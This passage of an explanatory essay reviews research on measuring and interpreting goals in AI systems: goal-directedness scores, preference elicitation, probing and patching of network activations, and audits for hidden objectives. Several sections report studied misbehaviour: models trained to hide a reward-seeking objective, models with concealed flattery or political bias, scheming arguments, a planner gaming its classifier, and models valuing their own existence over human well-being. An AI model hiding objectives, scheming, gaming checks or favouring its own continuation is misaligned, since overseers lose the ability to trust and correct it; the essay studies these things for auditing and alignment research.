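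All three philosophers can say that the mouse with the reward-minimising planner wants cheese, because wanting something means tending to act in ways that bring it about. Armstrong and Mindermann would call this link between wanting and acting a normative assumption, while interpretationists regard it as part of what "want" means. Interpretationists have more difficulty with the smoker who tries to quit every January, because the principle of charity doesn't determine whether the mistake is resolving to quit or continuing to smoke.

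### Measuring how well a goal predicts

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) quantify Dennett's idea. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, is how much better one can predict an agent's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a particular utility function than by assuming that it acts at random.

Their example is a mouse in the middle of a corridor with cheese at the left or right end, each equally likely. The mouse sees where the cheese is and moves towards it 80% of the time. The calculation has four steps:

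1. Choose a utility function, such as 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
2. For each level of success that an agent could achieve, find the policy that achieves it and is otherwise as random as possible. For a single choice, this is a Boltzmann policy, which moves towards the cheese with probability exp(β) / [exp(β) + exp(−β)].
3. Choose the β that predicts the mouse best. Here β is log 2, or about 0.69, which gives a probability of 0.8.
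4. Take the average logarithm of the probability that this policy gives to the mouse's actual moves, and subtract the same figure for random guessing.

The average for the Boltzmann policy is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. For guessing, it is log 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse's score is 0.19. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible score for a choice between two options. The table adds other mice and a utility function that depends only on which side the mouse ends up on.

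| What the mouse does | Score for getting cheese or not | Score for ending on the left or right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always moves towards the cheese | 0.69 | 0 |
| Moves towards it 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0 |
| Moves away from it 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0 |
| Always moves left | 0 | 0.69 |
| Tosses a coin | 0 | 0 |

Multiplying the utility function by a constant doesn't change the score, because β adjusts to compensate. This holds even if the constant is negative, which is why a mouse that avoids cheese scores as high as one that seeks it. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that consistently missing the cheese is no more likely to be an accident than consistently finding it. They add that one could assign a negative score to agents that do worse than chance, which would distinguish the two mice.

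The measure is less able to separate means from ends. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent can affect one variable only through another, it is at least as goal-directed towards the intermediate variable as towards the final one. If the mouse can eat the cheese only by reaching it, its behaviour is at least as good evidence that it wants to reach the cheese as that it wants to eat it. They consider this an advantage because an observer needn't look far into the future for evidence of a goal. But it also means that a high score for a variable doesn't show that the agent values it for its own sake.

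One experiment used policies trained to cross a windy 4-by-10 grid beside a cliff. The target was widened from one square to four, and the best policy for each version was scored by how well a utility function predicted its behaviour. When that function was the true reward, the scores fell as the task got easier, because reaching the target was then weaker evidence of trying to reach it. The scores stayed high when a program could search for any utility function over the squares. The best policies headed for the nearest target squares, so a narrower function that rewarded only those squares predicted their behaviour better than the true reward did.

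The result also depends on which variables the observer considers. Langosco's maze network, which went to the cheese at about 71% of forks, would score only 0.09 for cheese if each fork counted as a single choice. If the layout of the maze fully determined which way the network went, a utility function that took the layout into account would score 0.69. Any agent that never acts at random gets the highest possible score for the goal of performing exactly the actions it performs. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that scoring a language model on the text it writes would reveal little. They also warn that a low score may only mean that the observer measured the wrong variables.

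### Unwilling or unable

An agent that pursues a goal badly may lack skill or may not be trying very hard. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by comparing a model's performance with what it could achieve if it made full use of its abilities. Their score is

(actual result − random result) / (best result for its abilities − random result).

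Suppose a model has to build a tall tower from two blocks. Towers built from random pairs average 15 cm, the model measures blocks well enough that it should reach 18 cm, and its towers average 17 cm. Its score is (17 − 15)/(18 − 15), or about 0.67. A model that measures poorly can still score 1 if its towers are as tall as its measuring skill allows.

To estimate the middle figure, Everitt and colleagues gave each model the parts of the task separately. The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm tall, and the typical measurement error was 10% of a block's height, but a model could measure any number of times. The researchers first asked for the height of a single block and recorded the model's errors. They then simulated 10,000 builders that made errors of that size and always stacked the two blocks that seemed tallest. In other tasks, models had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal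 height, or build those towers while 20% of their actions went wrong at random.

Eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were tested in March and April 2025 on tasks with three, four or five blocks, with 30 runs of each version. Most models didn't make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure them several times, and then built a poor pair of towers without doing so.

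The length of the conversation didn't fully explain the decline. Gemini models generally did better when the experimenters led them through the same steps one at a time in a single long conversation. The models also ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests the score reflects something stable about each model. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped but didn't close the gap.

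These models are now several generations old, so the results are more useful as a test of the method than as a guide to current systems. The method assumes that a model uses more of its ability on short tasks than on long ones. If a model doesn't use its full ability even when it has only one block to measure, the shortfall will look like lack of skill and its score will be too high.

Everitt and colleagues also measure only effort towards the goal in the prompt. They point out that developers may have trained the models to keep answers short or finish quickly. A model that stops measuring early may be putting little effort into the tower task, or it may be trying hard to save time. The experiment separates skill from effort towards a known goal, but it can't distinguish low effort from a competing goal.

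### Utilities from forced choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, look for goals that nobody put in the prompt. They showed 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and asked which one the model preferred. The model could answer only "A" or "B", and they asked about each pair in both orders.

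They then fitted a Thurstonian model, in which the utility of each outcome varies at random around an average μ with a spread of σ. The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)],

where Φ is the cumulative distribution of a standard bell curve. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both spreads are 0.5, the model chooses x about 92% of the time. As with the Boltzmann-rational mouse, inconsistent answers reveal how strong a preference is.

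The larger a model was, the better a single set of utilities predicted its choices. Larger models also had fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Random choices would produce a cycle in 25% of triples, but the largest models did so in less than 1%. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have value systems that emerge with scale. They report that some models put their own existence above human well-being.

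The low rate of cycles in the model's choices is good evidence that the choices follow an order, but not that the order concerns the outcomes. A model that always picked the option that came first alphabetically would have no cycles, and a utility function would fit its choices perfectly. Rewording the options would reveal this pattern. "Someone gives you a pet parrot" describes the same outcome as "You receive a pet parrot", but it comes earlier alphabetically, so the model would rank it higher. If this kind of rewording substantially changes the fitted utilities, they describe preferences between sentences rather than outcomes.

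Swapping the order of the two options is a mild test of this kind. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were more consistent across such variations. However, they combine the answers from both orders, so a model that always says "A" is counted as indifferent. That is reasonable for such a model, but averaging over different wordings could also hide strong preferences that reverse with the wording.

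Repeating a question word for word doesn't test whether a preference depends on the phrasing either. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) applied the same method to 144 educational scenarios and asked about each of the 10,296 pairs ten times. This shows how much the answers vary by chance, but a preference that depended on the phrasing could appear in all ten answers.

An interpretationist would also ask whether the utilities predict anything besides more answers of the same sort. Goldstein and Levinstein think the crucial question is whether a language model's outputs are stable enough for goals to be the best explanation of them. They find language models' behaviour in games suggestive but not decisive.

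### No cheese, a black hole and too many cheeses

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) deny that any such measure is objective. They also tried and failed to read simple goals from the weights of small networks, but several of their objections concern only behaviour.

In one of their cases, a mouse wanders randomly through a maze that contains no cheese. Since no other strategy would get it more cheese, they argue that every possible mouse in this maze is equally goal-directed towards cheese. This is true because every mouse scores 0, which on this measure means that there is no evidence of the goal. Even a mouse that loves cheese would score 0 here, so the measure scores an agent in a particular environment and not the agent alone.

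Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that accounting for ability, as Everitt and colleagues do, might help with such cases. But in the empty maze, the actual, random and best possible results are the same, so Everitt's score is 0 divided by 0.

A better objection replaces the cheese with a black hole, which the mouse falls into whichever way it moves. If the observer records only whether the mouse falls in, every mouse scores 0. If the observer also records the side from which it falls in, a mouse that always goes left scores 0.69. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that whether this mouse counts as goal-directed depends on the observer's ontology. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this dependence when they warn about the choice of variables.

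The most serious difficulty is deciding how finely to specify the goal. The mouse may want this piece of cheese or any cheese. It may want to eat the cheese now, keep it for later, or get the protein in it. Rajcic and Søgaard ask more generally how we can distinguish a goal that consists of n conditions from one that has the same conditions and one more.

Experiments can answer many of these questions. An observer can swap the cheddar for mozzarella, or offer the protein by itself. But every experiment leaves further conditions untested, and adding a condition to the goal won't change its score if every trial met that condition. Some of these conditions would make a difference in a trial that nobody has run. An interpretationist can say that the mouse's disposition in that trial determines whether the condition is part of its goal, even if nobody finds out what the disposition is. If the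 mouse has no settled disposition, the goal is vague in that respect, as many human goals are. Someone who sets out to buy cheese may have no view on whether cream cheese would do.

Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice that compete for the same cheese. Each has to guess what the other will do and what the other guesses about it, and the calculations quickly become unmanageable. This limits the measure's practical use, but they say that failing to measure something isn't evidence that it is absent.

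### Are the patterns real?

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a goal-directedness score reveals only the relation between a system and the framework used to model it. They don't object to using such scores as practical tools, but they think several interpretations can be equally valid if each predicts successfully in its own context.

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett proposes that data contain a real pattern if there is a way to describe them more briefly than by listing every item. The pattern may have exceptions, and it exists whether or not anyone has noticed it.

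The 80% mouse passes this test. Recording 1,000 of its choices one by one, as "towards" or "away", takes 1,000 bits. Someone who knows that it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time can use a shorter code for the more common choice, and needs about 722 bits plus a statement of the rule. The saving of 278 bits, or 0.278 per choice, is MacDermott's score of 0.19 in different units (0.19 divided by log 2). The score therefore measures the strength of a pattern in Dennett's sense, before subtracting the bits needed to state the goal.

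Counting the length of the goal's description also rules out the trivial goal of doing whatever the system does. This goal predicts every action perfectly, but stating it takes as long as listing the actions, so it saves nothing. MacDermott and colleagues mention a penalty for complicated utility functions as an alternative to excluding actions from the list of variables. After a million choices the saving is 278,000 bits, so the choice between reasonable languages for stating the goal makes little difference.

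The score describes a relation, but that doesn't make it subjective. Whether a key fits a lock is also a relation, and it doesn't depend on who is looking. Any two observers who calculate how well the goal of reaching cheese predicts this mouse's behaviour will get 0.19. Dennett imagines Martians who can predict a stockbroker's every movement from physics alone, without knowing that he is buying shares. He says they would be missing something real, because countless other movements would have placed the same order.

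This reply answers the charge that goal-directedness exists only in the observer's interpretation, but it doesn't show that each agent has exactly one goal. A broad goal and a narrow one can both shorten the description of an agent's behaviour, perhaps equally well. Dennett accepts this. Identifying a single correct goal requires either something like Lewis's extra constraints or a fact that behaviour doesn't determine.

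### Does a network have a goal over and above its dispositions?

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, deny that there is any fact about what an AI system's true objective is. They are responding to the argument, which Carlsmith discusses in *Scheming AIs*, that training will probably produce a schemer because many goals would lead an AI to scheme and relatively few would not. They reply that similar counting would show that networks can't learn addition, because almost all the functions that fit 992 training problems give wrong answers to the rest. Yet a network trained on that many problems does well on new ones.

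Someone might answer that counting works for goals but not for behaviour, because goals explain behaviour. Belrose and Pope therefore attack *goal realism*, the view that goals are explanatorily fundamental. They prefer *goal reductionism*. On this view a network learns a collection of rules of thumb that different situations trigger, and talk of goals is a way to classify the resulting behaviour. One of their arguments has this structure:

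1. An agent's goal can't change unless its behaviour would change in some possible situation.
2. If one thing can't change without a change in another, the other is usually more basic.
3. So behaviour is more basic than goals.

The first premise is close to interpretationism, and anyone who thinks that the two mice in the kitchen had different desires will reject it. The reasoning behind the second would also make a network's weights more basic than its behaviour, because in a given situation the behaviour can't change unless the weights do. A goal could therefore still be one of the internal causes. Belrose and Pope concede that the argument isn't conclusive, since someone might identify goals with brain states directly.

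They add that a change of goal that made no difference in any situation would have no practical consequences. This is true only if the situations include further training. Two networks with different weights can give the same outputs, but the same further training may change them differently. Testing their outputs before that training would not reveal this difference.

Belrose and Pope also argue that even an explicit inner objective may reveal little about a system's goal. They imagine a hospital planner that prompts a language model for N plans, uses a classifier to estimate the chance that each will lead to a malpractice suit, and picks the plan with the lowest estimate. They think that with a large enough N, the system would find plans that exploit flaws in the classifier, such as endlessly cleaning the operating theatre and never operating, rather than blackmail the hospital into cancelling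 all surgery, as one might expect.

This is a good warning against trusting a component's label. But a goal realist can reply that the system's behaviour closely follows its inner objective if we take that objective to be the classifier's actual score, not the true risk of a lawsuit. If the scores of the proposed plans were spread evenly, the best of 9 plans would on average fall at the 10% mark, and the best of 999 at the 0.1% mark. The more plans the system considers, the more its choice depends on the classifier and the less on what the language model tends to propose.

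Their most empirical argument is that training is unlikely to produce a separate "goal slot" whose contents one could replace without changing the rest of the system. Networks trained as a whole for one task generally do better than systems assembled from reusable parts, and keeping a system ready for every possible goal takes a lot of resources.

Carlsmith already allowed for this in the report they criticise. He contrasts "clean" goal-directedness, with a goal and a separate engine for pursuing it, with "messy" goal-directedness, which emerges from a tangle of impulses and rules of thumb. Suppose someone who loves animals takes a job on a factory farm to earn money for animal charities. Her values aren't separate from her abilities, because her compassion affects how she handles the animals, and she will probably do the job worse than someone who enjoys the work.

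Carlsmith also points out that people can work out how to do a task they have never done before. Suppose a traveller to Vienna finds that the trains have stopped. She takes a bus she has never used, or hires a car if there is no bus. She chooses these actions with Vienna in mind, and her wish to get there explains why such different actions lead to the same place. Her planning counts against treating the goal as a label that observers attach afterwards, though it doesn't require a goal slot. Carlsmith expects AI systems that handle a wide range of tasks to need some of the same flexibility, though he leaves open how cleanly their goals will separate from the rest of their thinking.

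Belrose and Pope use an example from the philosopher Jerry Fodor to raise another difficulty for realists. A frog snaps at flies, and nearly all the small black dots it sees in its surroundings are flies. Natural selection would therefore have favoured a frog that aimed at dots just as much as one that aimed at flies. Fodor saw this as a problem for the theory of natural selection. Belrose and Pope reply that the frog has no goal that precise, and that evolution and training only need to produce the right behaviour in the situations a system is likely to meet.

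Belrose and Pope infer that an AI's goals are easy to predict, because a network that imitates its training data well will pursue the goals that the data illustrate. The agent that ran past the coin shows the weakness of this inference, because its training data illustrated two goals equally well. They acknowledge that it is a major open question which patterns determine behaviour in unfamiliar situations.

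Reductionism doesn't remove the worry about what a system will do outside its training, because one can restate that worry without goals, as a question about which dispositions training tends to produce. Commenters on the essay argue along these lines that the counting should weight each possibility by how strongly training favours it. Carlsmith's distinction between clean and messy systems also still applies, because it concerns how a network produces its behaviour, and two networks with the same dispositions could produce them differently.

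## Reading an objective from a network's internal states

A network's developers can study how it produces its behaviour by recording every activation, overwriting any of them and rerunning the network as often as they like. Researchers mostly use probes, which predict some property from the activations, and patching, which replaces activations to see whether the output changes. The concepts researchers start with partly determine what they can find with either tool.

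### Training a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the maze-solving mouse keeps track of which half of the maze the cheese is in. She trains a probe in four steps:

1. She chooses the labels, here "left" and "right". Nothing in the network determines this choice.
2. She runs the network on many mazes. For each one she records the activations in some layer, together with the correct label, which she has to know already.
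3. She trains the probe to predict the labels from the activations, while the network's own weights stay fixed. A linear probe can only multiply each activation by a weight and add up the results. A non-linear probe has at least one extra layer and can also respond to combinations of activations.
4. She tests the probe on new mazes and compares its score with a baseline, such as always giving the more common label.

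A good probe score shows that the activations vary with the label, but not that the label is the right one. If the cheese is the only yellow object in the mazes, "cheese on the left" and "yellow on the left" give exactly the same training data, and the researcher's choice of label determines what the probe's output is called.

A probe can also score well on information the network doesn't use. The picture of the maze contains the cheese's position, and no later layer can contain more information about the maze than the picture did, so the score measures how easily that kind of probe can extract the information. A mouse that always runs to the corner receives the same pictures, so a probe may well find the cheese's position in its activations, even though the cheese has no effect on where the mouse goes.

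### A map inside a language model

Arghal and colleagues probed GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI with about 20 billion parameters. The model received each maze as rows of symbols, with A for its position, G for the goal and # for a wall. It had to reach G in as few steps as possible, and it wrote a short piece of reasoning before choosing each move.

Arghal and colleagues first tested the model's behaviour on 300 grids with sides of 7 to 15 cells, ranging from open floors to dense mazes. The model made more mistakes on larger and denser grids. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than to accidental features of the layout. When two routes were equally short and one of them had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It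 also reached the goal slightly less often than on the same grids without a key (71.4% against 75.5%). They suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

The main probe was trained to classify one cell as agent, goal, wall, open space or padding (outside the grid). Its inputs were the cell's x and y coordinates and the layer 15 activations at the end of the prompt, just before the model began its reasoning. Running the probe on every cell produced a complete map, called a cognitive map in the paper.

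A non-linear probe classified about 70% of cells correctly. Its best result was 75.7%, on 11 by 11 grids, where a linear probe reached 39.1%. Arghal and colleagues conclude that the network encodes the maze non-linearly, but the comparison is unfair to the linear probe. The probe receives the same activations for every cell in a grid, so within that grid its score for each label is a constant plus fixed multiples of the cell's x and y coordinates. It can therefore divide the grid into at most five regions, one for each label, with straight edges and no dents or holes. It could not represent a ring of walls around an open space, however the network encoded the walls. A separate linear probe for each cell would be a better test.

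The non-linear probe found between 83% and 99% of the goal cells, depending on the size of the grid, but it also labelled neighbouring cells as the goal. The probe's single most likely goal cell was less than two steps from the true one on average, even on the largest grids.

They then checked whether the model's moves made sense according to these maps. For each move, they took the most likely positions of the agent and the goal, and worked out the best moves on the decoded map and in the true maze.

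| Side of grid | Moves right in the true maze | Moves right by the decoded map | Wrong moves that were right by the map |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |

On average, 82.5% of moves were right according to the decoded map, including 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the true maze. Arghal and colleagues infer that many of the model's failures came from a poor picture of the maze rather than a lack of goal-directedness. The decoded map seems to provide an independent estimate of what the agent believes, which behaviour alone could not provide.

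However, the moves fit the true maze better than the decoded map (86.9% versus 82.5% on average). Moves that were wrong on the map were usually right in the true maze, 87% of the time on the smallest grids and 61% on the largest. The model must therefore have had information about the maze that the probe missed, so the map is at best a rough copy of the model's internal representation of the maze.

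The researchers attribute the gap to using a single position each for the agent and the goal. When they allowed the 3, 5 or 10 most likely positions instead, the decoded maps fit the moves better than the true maze did. But if a move counts as right whenever it is consistent with any of the candidates, each extra candidate makes a match more likely. Some of the improvement would have occurred with extra positions chosen at random, and a comparison with random nearby squares would show how much.

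Arghal and colleagues also trained a decoder to predict the model's next ten moves at once from its activations. It got the next move right 41.5% of the time using activations from before the reasoning and 66.5% using those from after it, compared with 25% for random guessing. Before the reasoning, it got all of the first five moves right in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Guessing is a low standard, though, because routes often continue in one direction for several squares. The accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75% before the reasoning to 60% after it, which the researchers interpret as a shift from the layout of the maze to the choice of the next move.

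The model's move is nearly fixed by the end of its reasoning, yet the best decoder still failed to identify it a third of the time. Failing to decode something from a network is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't contain it.

The choice of labels limits what these maps can reveal about the model's objective. The researchers used "goal" as the label for the square marked G. Because the instructions were always to reach G, the probe couldn't learn to distinguish a square the model was trying to reach from a square marked G. Like the mouse's signal for the cheese, the map would be just as useful to a model instructed to avoid G. Keys had no label, so if the model did treat them as a minor goal, no map of this kind could have shown it.

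### Overwriting activations

Patching tests whether a network uses the information a probe finds. For example, two mazes might differ only in where the goal is, so that the best move is up in maze A and left in maze B.

1. Run the network on maze A and save its activations.
2. Run it on maze B, but overwrite some of the activations with the saved ones.
3. See whether the network now moves up instead of left.

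If patching changes the network's move, the overwritten activations carry something that affects the move. The researcher's choice of mazes brings in her own concepts, because she will probably take the activations to represent whatever differs between the mazes. If the goal in maze A is also nearer to a wall, the patch may have transferred the goal's distance from the wall rather than its location.

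In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) discusses a well-known case in which describing an edit to a language model as a change of belief overstated the result. Researchers used patching to find the layers that mattered most when the model completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". They then altered the network so that it answered "Rome", and it even advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower. But when the prompt was "Rome has a tower called", the altered network still didn't answer "the Eiffel Tower".

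Arghal and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B on pairs of 7 by 7 grids that had no best move in common and on which the model normally moved correctly. They replaced the model's activations on one grid with those from the other in layer 7, 15 or 23, either for the text of the grid or at the points where they had trained their probes. In 456 runs, the model never changed its move, but it did when they replaced activations in all the layers at once. In 144 control runs, where the same move was correct on both grids, the model made that move every time, so replacing activations didn't simply break it.

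They conclude that the information behind each move is spread across many layers. The failures with single layers support this, but the success with all layers is much weaker evidence. A language model gets its information about the maze from the activations for the grid's text, so replacing those in every layer is close to showing it the other maze. The other place where patching all the layers worked was just before the answer, where it replaces the numbers from which the model computes the answer. Either change should affect the move in almost any network.

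The layer 15 result is more informative. A probe could read a map from that layer's activations at the end of the prompt, and the map accounted for most of the model's moves. But overwriting those activations had no effect on the move. The model may have used other copies of the information, or it may never have used this copy. Arghal and colleagues accept that they haven't established a causal link.

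Editing activations worked better on the much smaller mouse network, where raising a single activation often redirected the mouse. To measure this control, Mini and colleagues removed the cheese and tried to steer the mouse to every square of 13 by 13 mazes. They scored each square by the geometric mean of the probabilities of each correct step on the direct route there. This score averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels that tracked the cheese.

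These scores still leave plenty of room for error. If a square ten steps away has a score of 0.647, the mouse has only a 1.3% chance of reaching it without a wrong step. The mouse was hardest to steer to squares far from the route to the top right corner, so its old habit of heading there was still affecting its path despite the edits.

The two networks probably respond so differently because of how they are built. In the mouse's network, everything passes through each layer in turn, so an edit halfway through affects all later calculations. A language model can draw on earlier text at every layer, including reasoning it has written, so a single edit leaves other copies of the information untouched.

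Mini and colleagues call the cheese-tracking channels goal representations. But the edits seem to have changed where the mouse registered the cheese, not its tendency to seek cheese, which is closer to changing a belief than a desire. Making the mouse run from the cheese, or seek something else, while its map of the maze stayed accurate would more clearly change its objective.

### One goal in many different networks

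Rajcic and Søgaard tried to read goals from a network's weights instead of its activations. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks. Both tasks were to sort points into two groups, but the points came from different distributions. They then trained linear and non-linear probes to predict from a network's raw weights which task it had learned, and neither kind did better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the kind of probe they used may explain this, but they argue that the deeper reason is that networks don't encode goals directly.

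They explain this by arguing that goals are multiply realisable, meaning very different internal arrangements can serve the same goal. This is true of even the simplest networks. Suppose a network multiplies a number x by a, multiplies the result by b, and answers "yes" if the output is positive. Task 1 is to answer "yes" when x is positive, and task 2 is to answer "yes" when x is negative.

| a | b | a × b | Task the network performs |
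| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| −2 | −3 | 6 | 1 |
| 2 | −3 | −6 | 2 |
| −2 | 3 | −6 | 2 |

No weighted sum of a and b separates the two tasks, so a linear probe on the weights will fail. The weights still determine the task, because the sign of a × b always gives the answer. A non-linear probe could learn this rule for two weights, but it might not find the right combination among hundreds of weights from at most 1,000 examples. Larger networks have more symmetries. For example, ten units in a hidden layer can be arranged in any of 3,628,800 orders without changing what the network does, as long as their connections move with them.

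The result could therefore be due to poor coordinates, even if goals do have an internal code. A simpler possibility is that the same sorting rule solved both tasks, leaving no difference for a probe to find. Running each network on points from both tasks would test this, but Rajcic and Søgaard don't report doing so. If each network did well only on its own task, the networks' weights must differ in a way that the probes missed. It's also doubtful whether sorting points counts as having a goal, since these networks don't make choices that bring about any outcome.

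Multiple realisability makes it hard to build a goal detector that would work on any network. It is less of a problem for someone who studies a single network, as Arghal and colleagues did, because the probe only has to learn that network's arrangement. But the researcher then needs a new set of correct labels for each network.

The network may also have no representation of its goal. Rajcic and Søgaard cite a study of mice in which brain activity tracked how far the animals had progressed through a task, whatever the goal was. They take this to show that an animal can reach a goal without representing it explicitly. If an AI system worked the same way, it would have a behavioural objective, but a search for an explicit representation of it would fail.

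### Looking for objectives that a model hides

The networks in the experiments described so far had not been trained to conceal anything. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, tested whether investigators could find an objective that a model had learned to hide. According to VentureBeat, they trained a version of Claude to seek high scores from reward models, even at the expense of what people wanted. They taught it 52 invented biases of reward models, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, even when it didn't suit the dish. They then trained it not to reveal this objective when asked.

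Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had its weights and a sample of its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send it prompts and read the answers, and failed despite much effort.

The experiment doesn't show that the successful teams succeeded because they looked inside the model, since they also had training data. Some of them used sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a set of activations as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Researchers name each number, or "feature", only after seeing which texts activate it. United Nations University's *The Looming Threat of AI Misalignment and Hidden Objectives* describes how teams used such features to find training documents about the biases, sometimes when searching the data by meaning had failed, but adds that searching the data sometimes worked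 just as well.

The Anthropic researchers also found a method that used only the model's text output. They had trained the model to conceal its objective when writing as the assistant, but when they had it write the user's next message instead, it sometimes revealed the objective in full. This makes the fourth team's failure harder to interpret, since the right prompt might have been enough. With one model and four teams, the result can't show how much each kind of access helped.

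*AuditBench* (Conmy, 2026) is a larger test, with 56 language models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or secretly favouring a particular country. Asking the models directly doesn't reveal these behaviours. An AI agent audited the models using different sets of tools. Tools for looking inside the models sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that used only the models' answers, especially when other language models supplied a wide variety of prompts.

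This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier audit. The agent may have been worse than human experts at using internal evidence. A hidden behaviour is also easier to find from a model's outputs than a hidden objective is. A model that flatters people will eventually do so if someone tries enough prompts, but an objective may affect behaviour only in situations nobody has tested.

In both audits, researchers could check the answer because they had planted the hidden behaviour themselves, but this may also have made the tests too easy. Marks and colleagues trained their model on documents that described the biases in plain English, so a human description of the objective existed before the model encoded it. An objective that arose by accident in training might not match any existing description. Conmy reports that models trained on such documents were easier to audit than models trained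 on examples of the behaviour. One possible reason is that the documents give a model words for what it does.

A feature's name can also suggest more than the evidence supports. Chalmers discusses a feature that researchers named "sycophancy", which is active when Claude is being sycophantic. But a person can flatter others without having the concept of flattery, let alone the goal of flattering anyone. The feature might represent that concept or that goal, or it might only indicate a habit of flattering.

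### A log of beliefs and goals

Chalmers thinks that interpretability research, the study of how AI systems work, should pay more attention to the difference between which concepts are active in a system and what the system believes or wants. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system could be representing an order to kill humans or an order not to. Even identifying a whole proposition doesn't establish the system's attitude to it. A system that represents the outbreak of a war may believe that it has happened, want it to happen or merely be considering what would follow if it did.

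He therefore proposes *propositional interpretability*, finding out what attitudes a system has to which propositions. The long-term aim is "thought logging", an automatic record of a system's beliefs, goals and probabilities as they change. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, then the judgement that a certain queen move will win, with a probability of 0.8, then the goal of making that move. Chalmers allows very simple systems to have attitudes in a broad sense, such as a thermostat with the goal of keeping a room at 70 degrees, so his proposal doesn't depend on whether AI systems have minds.

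Chalmers starts from the computational facts about an AI system and any relevant facts about its surroundings, whereas Lewis started from all the physical facts about a person. The computational facts are much easier to obtain than facts about someone's brain. Identifying the system's beliefs and goals from them still requires a theory of what makes an internal state a belief or a goal with a particular content, and philosophers have several rival theories.

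Current methods would produce only a small part of such a log. Probes work best for beliefs, because researchers can compare a probe's output with the facts. A researcher training a probe to detect that the cheese is on the left can label each example by looking at the maze. To train one that detects the goal of reaching the cheese, she would need examples of networks or situations in which she already knew the goal. Chalmers says it isn't obvious how to extend probing to goals without this independent information.

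The labels could come from how a network was trained. Dylan Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera trained classifiers to tell whether activations came from a network trained with sparse or dense rewards, and treated sparse rewards as a sign of goal-directedness. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that such a method has to learn what a goal is from its examples. Those examples would be misleading if the network had learned something other than its training reward, as happened with the agent that ran past the coin.

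The reasoning that language models write before they answer is in words and often mentions goals, but it tends to be an incomplete log. Chalmers also notes that models often give false accounts of why they said something.

### Whether internal readings need behaviour

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, doubt that researchers can identify beliefs or goals by looking inside a system and checking what they find against a list of features. They argue that researchers tend to find their own concepts in the system. In one of their examples, a network learned to predict moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves, without seeing a board. Probes could recover the positions of the pieces, but the results depended heavily on whether researchers labelled the pieces "black" and "white" or "mine" and "yours".

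The arithmetic is the same as for the network that multiplied by a and then b. A piece is black if it is "mine" on black's turn or "yours" on white's turn. If the network stores "mine" and "yours", a linear probe for "black" will do badly because it can't combine whose piece it is with whose turn it is.

Friedman and Duede raise the same worry about probes for truth. A researcher may train a probe on statements labelled true or false, but the network may represent whether experts widely believe a statement rather than whether it is true. For ordinary statements about geography, truth and expert belief nearly always agree.

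They also argue that probes can't distinguish between mental states that have similar effects. A lawyer may accept for a trial that her client is honest, without believing it. Her acceptance guides what she says in court just as a belief would, so a probe trained on her speeches might detect the same state either way. Acceptance varies with the practical stakes, while belief should respond to evidence and stay much the same across contexts, so one could test whether she believes he is honest by seeing whether she would lend him money.

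Even a detailed view of the mechanism may allow opposite interpretations. When Claude was writing a rhyming couplet, researchers found that it seemed to have selected "hat" as the last word, while "cat" still influenced how it wrote the line. The philosopher Iwan Williams took this as evidence against a real commitment to "hat". Friedman and Duede reply that people who have chosen one plan often act in ways that keep a second one open. They think deciding which description is better would require seeing how Claude behaves in many situations.

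The example they follow comes from neuroscience. Researchers studying fish that sense their surroundings with electric fields had been applying electrical signals to the whole body. The researchers realised only after watching the fish hunt that these signals resemble communication from other fish, whereas prey affects only a small area of the body. When they applied signals to a smaller area, they discovered a mechanism for processing them that their earlier experiments had missed.

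Friedman and Duede want work on internal mechanisms to start from behaviour in a wide range of settings. They also ask for severe tests, which a hypothesis would almost certainly fail if it were false. Probing is not a severe test of whether a network uses some information, since a probe may score well even if the network ignores that information.

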